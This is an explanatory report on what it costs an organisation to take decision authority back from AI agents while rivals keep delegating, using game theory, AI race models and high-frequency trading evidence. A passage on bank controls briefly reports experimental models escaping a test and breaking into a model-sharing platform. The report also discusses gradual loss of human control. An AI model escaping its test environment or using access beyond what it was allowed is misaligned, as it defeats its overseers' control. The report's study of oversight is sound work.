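# Taking authority back from AI while rivals keep delegating: what it costs and how the cost can be reduced

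## What it means to withdraw authority from AI when rivals do not

Companies, armed forces and governments now let AI systems make many decisions that their staff used to make. An organisation may later want to take those decisions back, perhaps because the system made an expensive mistake, or because its work has become too fast or intricate for anyone to follow. Taking them back is often technically easy, but rivals may leave their own systems in charge and gain an advantage by doing so.

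Two online retailers that sell to the same customers might both use AI agents, programs built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to set prices and reorder stock. The first retailer can go back to having the software suggest a price and an employee decide, but the second doesn't intend to. The first retailer's prices would then change only during office hours, while the second's would also change overnight. Whether the first can afford the switch depends on how many sales it loses as a result, and on whether anything could lead the second to switch too.

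Delegation means letting an AI system take decisions or actions that people took before or could take instead. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to such agents fails, defines it similarly, as the transfer of authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability. Most firms would not go that far, since a retailer still has to answer to its customers for a wrong price, no matter who or what set it.

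Withdrawal, or revocation, means taking back some or all of the authority delegated to AI, temporarily or permanently. An actor withdraws alone if its rivals do not also withdraw. In a matched withdrawal, several rivals withdraw, each on condition that the others do the same. The competitive penalty is what an actor loses relative to its rivals by withdrawing authority when they do not.

On paper, the power to withdraw is part of what delegation means. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns people who let software agents use their online accounts, defines the right to delegate as revocable; without revocation, delegation begins to resemble handing over the account. The retailer passes this test because it has a switch, but the switch is of little use if the retailer can't afford to use it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability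 to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. By that definition, the retailer may control every one of its agents and still have lost control of the more important decision of whether to keep delegating to them. It has lost that control if competition prevents it from withdrawing their authority and staying in business.

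### Degrees of authority

Between advice and full independence lie intermediate degrees of authority. Most withdrawals move one step down this scale and leave the AI in use.

| Degree of authority | What the pricing agent does | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Suggests a new price | Decides, and changes the price |
| AI acts after approval | Prepares the change and waits | Approves or rejects it |
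| AI acts unless vetoed | Gives notice, then changes the price after a set time | Can stop the change within that time |
| AI acts unsupervised | Changes the price | Sees the result later, if at all |

Scales of autonomy predate AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. For agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. In their running example, the model, tools, computer and request (a question about the economic impact of generative AI) stay the same across levels. At the operator level, the user plans the work and the agent offers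 search terms. At the consultant level, the agent makes the plan and carries it out, while the user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over.

So the retailer can keep the same model and change only what the model may do without asking. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task, tool and company policy. The retailer's agents might keep reordering socks unsupervised but stop for approval before cutting any price by more than a tenth.

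*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that humans cannot approve every action of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. It recommends requiring approval at chosen points, monitoring the agent in between, and loosening the requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Withdrawing authority means tightening those requirements again.

Some American banks have recently withdrawn some authority from their AI agents. According to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), several large and mid-sized banks began to restrict their agents after experimental OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The banks still use the agents but limit which systems they can reach, which credentials they hold and how long they can keep working.

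A second case is disputed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon, after a series of outages, told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

A rule that requires human approval may also change very little. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states. To check for this, it suggests evidence such as how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch wrong proposals that a tester has slipped in. Approval as a formality also complicates any estimate of the competitive penalty, because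 a firm that rubber-stamps its agents' decisions has barely withdrawn authority and will probably lose almost nothing to rivals.

### Costs that have nothing to do with rivals

Even if it had no competitor, a retailer that puts employees back in charge of prices would set them more slowly than software does and have to pay wages for the work. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that excessive oversight reduces the efficiency gained by delegating, and that reviewers can do their job worse when requests reach them too often or under time pressure.

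Changing over also costs money, because the retailer has to hire or retrain staff, rewrite procedures and perhaps run both arrangements side by side for a while. At least one of the banks in the Reuters report already has backup plans to keep operations running if it has to shut an agent down. The retailer pays this cost once, but it may rise the longer the retailer waits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, argues that extended use of AI weakens the mental capacities needed to oversee it. If that is right, a retailer whose agents have set prices for five years may have nobody on staff who still knows how to set them.

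Suppose both retailers withdrew authority from their agents on the same day and to the same degree. Each would still lose efficiency and pay for the changeover, but neither would lose customers to the other for being slow. The first retailer's competitive penalty is therefore the sales it loses only because the second keeps its agents running.

Lost efficiency contributes to the competitive penalty but does not determine its size. Slow repricing may lose the first retailer few sales if shoppers rarely compare prices, but a delay of some hours could lose it a great many if most shoppers arrive through a comparison site. Withdrawing can even become an advantage if the second retailer's agents misprice its whole catalogue one night. An agreement between the retailers could remove the competitive penalty, but it would not reduce the loss of efficiency or skills.

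### Why each side waits for the other

If the second retailer knew that the first was going to withdraw, it might withdraw too, or it might keep delegating to AI. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations, one leading to each choice.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by delegating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither delegated. Suppose two retailers' AI agents undercut each other until neither retailer makes a profit, so that both would prefer a market without agents. If the first retailer withdraws its agents, the second can keep using its own and take the first's customers. If the first does not withdraw, the second needs its agents to keep its customers. A promise to withdraw is therefore worth little, since each retailer would gain by breaking it. The incentives have to change,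 for example through a fine or customers who will pay more for human decisions.

In an assurance game, each side prefers to withdraw if it is confident that the other will, and to delegate if it is not. Here the second retailer distrusts its agents enough to give them up, whatever the effect on its customer numbers, provided that its rival does the same. Both firms may still go on delegating for years because each fears stopping alone. Good information can help them stop, and verification provides it by checking, without relying on trust, that a rival has done what it agreed to do. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of the two games a pair of rivals is in, since in both the rivals delegate and complain about it.

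States also face a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe. A government might let AI launch its missiles in reply to an attack, so that a surprise strike cannot catch it unprepared. Its neighbour then has less time to correct a false alarm and may automate its own launches for the same reason, which leaves both in more danger even though neither wanted a war. Taking authority back from AI could in principle reverse this process, but the state that goes first must accept being slower than its neighbour for a time, without being sure of its neighbour's intentions.

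More than one of these problems can be present at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives two reasons why the major powers would not keep to a voluntary halt in AI development. Militaries want the capabilities that a halt would forbid, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. And without verification, each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret, which is how cooperation fails in an assurance game. Better inspection would help with the second problem but not the first. The paper's proposal relies on deterrence, with states threatening to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects.

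### The argument that nobody can afford to refuse

In a passage on the "erosion of control", Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how competition might lead people to give up authority they would rather keep. Their scenario begins with firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions and fall behind competitors that do. People who try to maintain oversight find that business now moves faster than they can follow. Replacing human managers comes to seem inevitable, because any other course "courts immediate economic disadvantage".

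From there, dependence on AI leads to more dependence. Systems that started out writing e-mails come to run departments and supply chains, and everyone else needs more AI to keep pace. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to take command again. The paper compares this with power grids, which a society cannot shut off without immense harm. The pressure is stronger on armed forces, because a force without AI would be outmatched, and governments end up relying on automated defence. People hand over power in small steps that each save time or money, without a machine ever seizing it.

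This argument involves two costs. One is the competitive penalty of falling behind rivals. The other is the cost of changing over, which includes lost skills and entangled infrastructure and would remain even if every rival agreed to withdraw on the same day. If the argument is right about entanglement, a late agreement may help much less than an early one. The argument also concerns firms that refuse to rely on AI for decisions at all. A retailer that moves its agents from acting unsupervised to acting unless vetoed still relies on AI, and it's not obvious that it would fare the same.

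*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this milder case because it discusses firms that use AI but keep strict human oversight. It describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, rather than the sudden AI takeover described in most earlier writing on the danger. People influence these institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the institutions need human work and so have to keep people willing and able to do it. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought.

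Competition makes the process hard to refuse. Firms that insist on strict oversight lose out to firms that cede more decisions to AI, and the same is true of states. AI can gain authority this way even if nobody is persuaded that ceding it is wise, because cautious actors shrink while the others grow. The paper therefore expects little from an actor that abstains alone.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an informal reply, disputes how strong this pressure is. It asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves. It argues that governments can regulate companies and that there are few players to coordinate. These players also meet repeatedly, so any prisoner's dilemma between them is iterated, which makes stable cooperation possible. This seems a fair point about a handful of AI developers or two great powers,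 but it's weaker for thousands of retailers unless a government steps in.

The reply also argues that a gradual danger leaves time to respond as problems appear. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect turning back to become harder while everyone waits. Much depends on whether people's understanding of the problem grows faster than the difficulty of acting on it. The reply also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad if the AI reliably pursues what its users want; withdrawing authority from such a system could be a grave mistake. It concedes that competition is much more worrying when AI does not reliably do this.

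*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), another critique, observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, the rival's agents would stop improving, and the penalty for withdrawing authority from AI might stop growing.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not quantify the competitive disadvantage that they say erodes human control. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure human influence, but they do not estimate what a firm or a state would lose by keeping more of it. The size of the loss matters because a retailer that loses one sale in a hundred and one that goes bankrupt have both suffered a competitive disadvantage, but only the second had no real choice. The loss also depends on who withdraws authority. A shop with loyal customers, an air force and an AI developer well ahead of its nearest rival could each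 take the same step down the scale and lose very different amounts.

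## Working out when withdrawing alone costs more than it saves

Whether an actor should withdraw alone depends on how much it would lose by being slower than its rivals and how much it would gain by avoiding the risks of its own AI system. Simple arithmetic is enough to compare the two, and it also shows whether a pair of rivals is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

### Two rivals and one unknown cost

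Suppose a retailer and its only rival each earn 10 a month (in, say, tens of thousands of dollars) if both let AI agents set their prices, and 9 if both withdraw. If only one delegates, it earns 12 and the other earns 5.

These earnings leave out the harm the agents may do. Each retailer's delegation costs both retailers 2 a month in expected harm, perhaps because erratic prices put shoppers off buying online. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 counts as 2. A retailer that delegates also loses an amount, k, from trouble that affects only itself, such as having to honour orders at a mistaken price.

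If both retailers delegate, each gets 10 − 2 − 2 − k = 6 − k. A retailer that delegates alone gets 12 − 2 − k = 10 − k and leaves its rival with 5 − 2 = 3. If both withdraw, there is no harm to subtract and each keeps 9.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both withdraw: each gets | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| One delegates alone: it gets | 9.5 | 8 | 6 |
| One withdraws alone: it gets | 3 | 3 | 3 |
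| Both delegate: each gets | 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Best choice if the rival withdraws | Delegate | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Best choice if the rival delegates | Delegate | Delegate | Withdraw |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Withdrawing is best whatever the rival does |

If the rival has withdrawn, the retailer gets 10 − k by delegating and 9 by withdrawing, so it prefers to withdraw once k is above 1. If the rival delegates, the retailer gets 6 − k by delegating and 3 by withdrawing, so it prefers to withdraw only once k is above 3. When k is between 1 and 3, each retailer prefers to do what the other does, so they can end up both withdrawing, with 9 each, or both delegating, with only 6 − k each.

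If a retailer doesn't expect its rival to withdraw too, only the threshold at k = 3 matters. Withdrawing alone cuts its earnings from 10 to 5. Of the 5 it loses, 1 is efficiency that it would lose even if both withdrew, and 4 is the competitive penalty. In return, it avoids the harm of 2 + k that its own agents would have done to it. Withdrawing alone therefore leaves it better off when 2 + k is more than 5, which means k is more than 3. The harm from the rival's agents doesn't affect the decision, because the retailer suffers it either way.

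The retailer also has no reason to count the harm of 2 that its agents do to its rival, and this problem grows with the number of competitors. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a study of coordination failures, traces the point to the economist Thomas Schelling. If the total harm is fixed and N actors share it, each bears only about 1/N of the harm it causes, so it gains less from its own restraint as N grows. In the example, each delegation does a total harm of 4. If eight retailers shared that harm instead of two, each would bear a harm of only 0.5 from its own agents. With the same earnings, k would then have to exceed 4.5 before withdrawing alone left a retailer better off.

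### What liability, agreements and verification change

If the law makes each retailer compensate the other for the harm its agents cause, which is 2, liability effectively raises k by 2. A k of 0.5 becomes 2.5, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A k of 2 becomes 4, and the retailer then withdraws whatever its rival does.

An agreement doesn't change k, but a fine for delegating while the other side keeps its word would lower the payoff from delegating alone. At k = 0.5, delegating alone yields only 0.5 more than withdrawing together, so any fine above 0.5 removes the incentive. The fine doesn't help a retailer whose rival never signed. That retailer still needs a k above 3 to gain from withdrawing. An agreement without a fine changes no payoffs, but it may still help in an assurance game by making each side more confident that the other will withdraw.

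Verification can affect how confident the retailer is that its rival will withdraw. Call the probability of that p. The retailer should withdraw if k is greater than the average of the two thresholds, weighted by their probabilities: 1 × p + 3 × (1 − p), or 3 − 2p. At k = 2 it needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will withdraw, and at k = 1.2 more than 90 per cent. At k = 0.5 no inspection can justify withdrawing, since delegating pays more even when the rival has certainly withdrawn. Inspection may still be useful there, because a breach has to be detected before anyone can be fined for it.

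### Penalties that grow

So far we have assumed that every month is the same. If k is 4, the retailer that withdraws alone loses 5 and saves 6 each month, and it can go on like that for years. A fixed penalty like this is plausible if the rival's only advantage is that its prices also change overnight.

A penalty compounds if the rival's advantage in one month helps it gain a bigger one in the next. Suppose the rival uses each month's sales data to improve its agents, so that the retailer's loss starts at 1 and grows by a fifth every month. The loss stays below the saving of 6 for ten months, then reaches 6.2 in month 11. In month 14 it reaches 10.7, which is more than the retailer earned when both delegated and enough to ruin the business. But total savings by then are 84 and total losses are about 59, so a decision-maker who looked only at results to date would conclude that the withdrawal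 was going well.

If the retailer went back to delegating in month 11, the rival's agents would still have ten months of extra learning, and at best the gap would stop growing. A temporary withdrawal therefore does lasting harm if the penalty compounds, whereas a fixed penalty ends on the day the retailer switches its agents back on. Few advantages grow at a constant rate for long, though, and the rival's agents may run out of things to learn.

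Dasdan notes that repeated dealings can make restraint easier if the players are patient enough and breaches are detected and punished. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma at k = 0.5, both retailers have withdrawn but will return to delegation for good if either cheats. A retailer that cheats gains an extra 0.5 for one month and then loses 3.5 in every later month. Neither will cheat as long as it values next month's money at an eighth or more of this month's. This condition is easy to meet, but it assumes that a month of cheating gives no lasting advantage. If the cheat's lead compounds, the punishment may come too late to matter.

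In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how such a race stops. In their model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed, and each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end all profits. Either firm can stop for good and keep earning from what it has already built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the risk from a further advance outweighs its extra profit. Rivalry delays that point. In one example they plot, two firms that could not take market share from each other would stop after about 1 unit of time. If share depends moderately on who has the better technology, they may continue until about 3.5.

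A firm that stops first is stuck with its current technology while its rival, not yet aware that it has stopped, keeps advancing. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses business and remains exposed to the disaster. If firms take long enough to notice that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race until the disaster comes. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both race until the disaster in every equilibrium. Faster detection can backfire when trust between the firms is moderate, because it makes waiting for the other to stop first more attractive.

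These results assume that stopping is irreversible, which fits withdrawal poorly because a retailer can turn its agents back on within the day. Being able to restart makes stopping first less risky for the retailer, but also gives its rival less reason to believe the stop will last.

### Models in which caution costs speed

Other researchers have modelled how careful competitors in a race choose to be. Most of these models are about races to develop a new technology, whereas withdrawal is about how an organisation uses one. But leaving decisions with people is also a precaution that slows an organisation down, so much of the reasoning still applies.

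*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards rivals, so a team with an enmity of 1 would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

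The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times its enmity. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

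safety = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they choose full safety.

Knowledge about capabilities generally makes this race more dangerous. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when each knows both. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. With full knowledge, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to full safety, so a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions.

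Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams reduces the danger, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than to know only their own.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the team with the best score is certain to win, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. The second is that every team has to compete. A team can choose how careful to be, but it can't decide that the technology isn't worth building.

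In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states competing for a military technology, where a lead in performance improves a state's odds of winning but does not guarantee it. The size of the improvement depends on what they call the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65 per cent at 6 and 99 per cent at 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then makes a state much more likely to win.

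In this version, learning about a rival can raise or lower the risk. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but drastically reduce their precautions if they discover they are close. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about knowledge therefore depends a good deal on their assumption that the best score always wins.

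One of the paper's historical examples is the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. The case fits the model, though the paper uses such cases as illustrations, not as tests of its argument. An actor that overestimates its rival's AI might similarly keep delegating authority that it could safely take back.

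The size of the prize and the gap between the rivals also matter in two related models. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a mutual pause is stable under more conditions if the winner's advantage is smaller or if there is moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is well behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

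*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who meet in pairs and tend to imitate the more successful rather than calculate an equilibrium. A developer may always be safe, always be unsafe, or start out safe and then copy its rival's last move. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and work s times as fast, but they run a risk, r, of a setback that wipes out their gains.

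In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way. Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe ones also split it, but they finish s times as fast and collect only if they escape a setback, which has probability r. An unsafe pair therefore does s × (1 − r) times as well as a safe pair, and safety is better for everyone if r is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize and leaves the safe one almost nothing. Over one meeting with each type, a safe developer collects half a prize and an unsafe one collects one and a half prizes, multiplied by s × (1 − r). Safe conduct therefore spreads only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

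For developers who gain 50% in speed (s = 1.5), the risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, everyone is better off being fast. Above 0.78, safe conduct spreads without any rules. Between the two, developers would be better off safe but become unsafe anyway. The same payoffs imply that only part of this middle range is a prisoner's dilemma. Once the risk is above about 0.67, a developer with a safe rival does better by staying safe too, which makes it an assurance game. Safe conduct still fails to spread there because safe developers lose so much when they meet an unsafe one.

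In a long race, regular income matters more than the distant prize, and safe conduct usually prevails if unsafe developers run a fair risk of getting caught. Rules can even do harm in this case by discouraging risks that are worth taking. The risk r works much like k in the retail example, since it falls on the developer that takes it. According to Han and colleagues, spreading the setback among the competitors does not move the thresholds in a short race, but more competitors widen the range in which developers act unsafely even though they would be better off acting safely.

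### Whether the race is real

All these models start from payoffs that somebody chose. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts objects that people call AI development an arms race without checking that it has the payoffs of one. She begins with a game in which a side loses 1 by building weapons and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone. Each side then does better by building, whatever the other does.

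Now suppose that if either side builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. A side that builds alone can expect to lose 1. If both build, each can expect to lose 6, and a side that holds back while the other builds loses 10. If neither builds, neither loses anything. Each side then does best by copying the other, as in an assurance game. With the rest of Grace's numbers unchanged, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and building is never worthwhile if it is above 90 per cent.

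*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, works out the first of these thresholds for superintelligence. If the value of winning is W and the harm from disaster is D, building alone stops being worthwhile once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad. The essay treats nine as a conservative figure. A commenter replies that winning could be at least as good as disaster is bad, especially to a leader who hopes superintelligence will greatly extend human life.

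People who argue for racing usually stress how terrible losing would be. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. The essay's formula contains no term for losing, and the retail example shows why. Suppose a retailer that withdraws alone earns 3 instead of 5. The threshold at k = 3 rises to k = 5, but the threshold at k = 1 doesn't change, because nobody loses to a rival that has also withdrawn. At k = 2 the two retailers are still in an assurance game, but each must now be more than 75 per cent sure that the other will withdraw, up from 50 per cent. Fear of losing can therefore make a matched withdrawal much harder to reach without making it unstable once both sides trust it.

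Grace adds that caution can be the best policy even against a rival that is racing. In one of the essay's models, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety. The best response is still to spend everything on safety, because half of one side's safety work also protects the other. This argument seems weaker for withdrawal, because a retailer that puts people back in charge of its prices doesn't make its rival's agents safer unless it shares what it learns.

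*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion for two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most work. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both are likely to hurry. If the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still hurry. But the model assumes that exactly one of the countries is sure to build the technology, so it leaves out the possibility that matters most to Grace, which is that neither does.

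In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. What they learn makes up for part of the penalty for being late.

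Another reply is that people's beliefs about the payoffs matter more than the true payoffs. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) distinguishes people who are racing from incentives that reward racing, just as chess champions may play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The possibility of racing without such incentives is a good reason to question the race, but a competitor still has to deal with rivals who believe in it. Grace's earlier essay concedes that if an opponent is racing by mistake, doing nothing may make little sense, at least without also talking to them.

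More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition saying that no laboratory can slow down alone under such intense competition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as favouring a pause if every competitor joined. If the two heads meant it, they were describing an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

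An experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond more to their rival than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 participants for a race of at least five rounds. Safe development moved a player 1 step per round. Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

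Participants were no less likely to choose unsafe development when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They chose it more often after their opponent had just done so. They also seemed to choose it more often when they were behind, but the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers had not planned either of these last two analyses in advance. Moving faster was an advantage in this game, so participants were right to think they were in a race.

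Grace seems right that fast development by everyone isn't evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. But in an assurance game, a rival's mistaken belief still matters, because if the rival is going to delegate, whatever its reason, the best response is to delegate too.

The payoffs also differ from person to person. Grace pointed out in TIME in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter to most people, though it matters a great deal to the researchers and investors involved. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may face a prisoner's dilemma even if the company's shareholders do not.

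### What a decision-maker has to estimate

The estimates can be rough as long as they put k on the right side of each threshold. A decision-maker needs to make these estimates for the rival too, whose k may be quite different. If the retailer's k is 4 and its rival's is 0.5, the retailer withdraws and the rival keeps delegating, which leaves the retailer with 3 and the rival with 9.5.

| Quantity | In the retail example | What it affects |
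|---|---|---|
| Efficiency lost even if rivals withdraw too | 1 | What a matched withdrawal costs |
| Further loss if rivals keep delegating (the competitive penalty) | 4 | Whether withdrawing alone is affordable |
| Gain from delegating while rivals hold back | 3 | How tempting it is to break an agreement |
| Expected harm from one's own delegation that falls on oneself | 2 + k | What withdrawing saves |
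| Expected harm from a rival's delegation | 2 | How much an agreement is worth |
| Probability that rivals will withdraw, and whether one's own withdrawal would raise it | p | Whether to go first in an assurance game |
| Growth of the penalty over time, and how much of it would remain after a return to delegation | None if fixed, a fifth per month if compounding | How long a withdrawal can last |
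| Size of one's lead, and how much a small lead matters | No lead | How much caution one can afford |
| Time needed to notice that a rival has resumed delegation | None | How much one could lose to a rival that cheats |

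## Estimating the penalty for a firm in a market

The competitive penalty of 4 a month in the retail example was an assumption. Real penalties are hard to observe because firms rarely take authority back from software, and almost never in a way that allows a clean comparison with rivals. The most precise evidence comes from stock exchanges, where computers time every message and researchers can work out what slower firms lose.

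### What slowness costs a trader

A market maker is a firm that posts prices at which it will buy and sell a share, and earns the gap between the two. Suppose it offers to sell at £10.01, and then public news makes the share worth £10.05. The market maker wants to cancel its offer, but anyone can still buy at £10.01 until the cancellation reaches the exchange. A faster trader buys first and makes 4 pence at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping, or picking off a stale quote.

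Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute the race for speed to exchanges processing messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If ten equally fast firms see the same news at once, one tries to cancel its quote while nine try to buy, so the quote's owner loses nine times in ten. A firm therefore gains by being slightly faster than its rivals, however fast they are. The typical chance to profit from a price gap between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit per chance hardly changed. A firm that kept its 2005 speed would have fallen further behind every year.

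People can't take part in such a contest because they need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measures how often these races happen and what they cost. Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to buy or cancel, so they don't show who lost. The paper instead uses the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages for the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. It counts a race when at least two participants made such attempts on the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

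They found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, in each share among the 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the next participant by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. The average prize was about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. Yet the prizes added up to some £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

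Slower firms lost only slightly more per pound traded than the fastest ones. Aquilina and colleagues compared the six firms that won the most races with all the others, measuring what each group made or lost on its posted quotes once the price had moved. When other traders picked off their quotes in races, the six lost 1.70 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the value traded, and the others lost 1.93. Across all trades on their quotes, in races and outside them, the six lost 0.09 basis points and the others 0.30, a difference of about £20 on every £1 million traded.

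A firm that put people back in charge of its quotes would probably lose much more. The slower firms in this comparison still relied on machines, and about 86 per cent of their attempts to cancel came within three thousandths of a second of the start of a race. The comparison also leaves out what fast firms earn by sniping others. The top six firms won 82 per cent of races, so if they split that share of the British prize money equally, each would get roughly £8 million a year. A firm that gave up its speed would lose nearly all of that.

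Even so, slowness did not drive firms out of the market. Firms outside the top six had posted 58 per cent of the quotes, by value, that traders took in races. In an extension of the theory, Aquilina and colleagues show that a slow market maker can be too late every time and still break even, because the gap between buying and selling prices is wide enough to cover the losses. That wider gap costs investors about half a basis point, or £50 on a £1 million trade, which matters to a large fund but hardly at all to a household.

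The same delay therefore costs two firms in one market very different amounts. A sniper loses its whole business if a human must approve each trade, while a pension fund that buys shares to hold for ten years can have a committee approve each purchase and lose almost nothing to faster traders.

### A market rule that makes slowness affordable

Budish and colleagues propose replacing the rule that rewards speed with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price. A trader who is ten millionths of a second faster than a rival then benefits only if news breaks in the last ten millionths of a second of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time.

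The auction also helps a market maker that misses the interval. Suppose its offer to sell at £10.01 still stands when several fast traders know that the share is worth £10.05. In continuous trading, the earliest of them gets the share for £10.01. In the auction, their orders are processed together, so they have to outbid one another. This pushes the price towards £10.05, and the market maker receives that price. In theory, even a person who took a minute to approve each quote would lose little to public news, provided at least two faster traders were competing for the share. A trader who had worked out something nobody else knew could still profit at the slow firm's expense.

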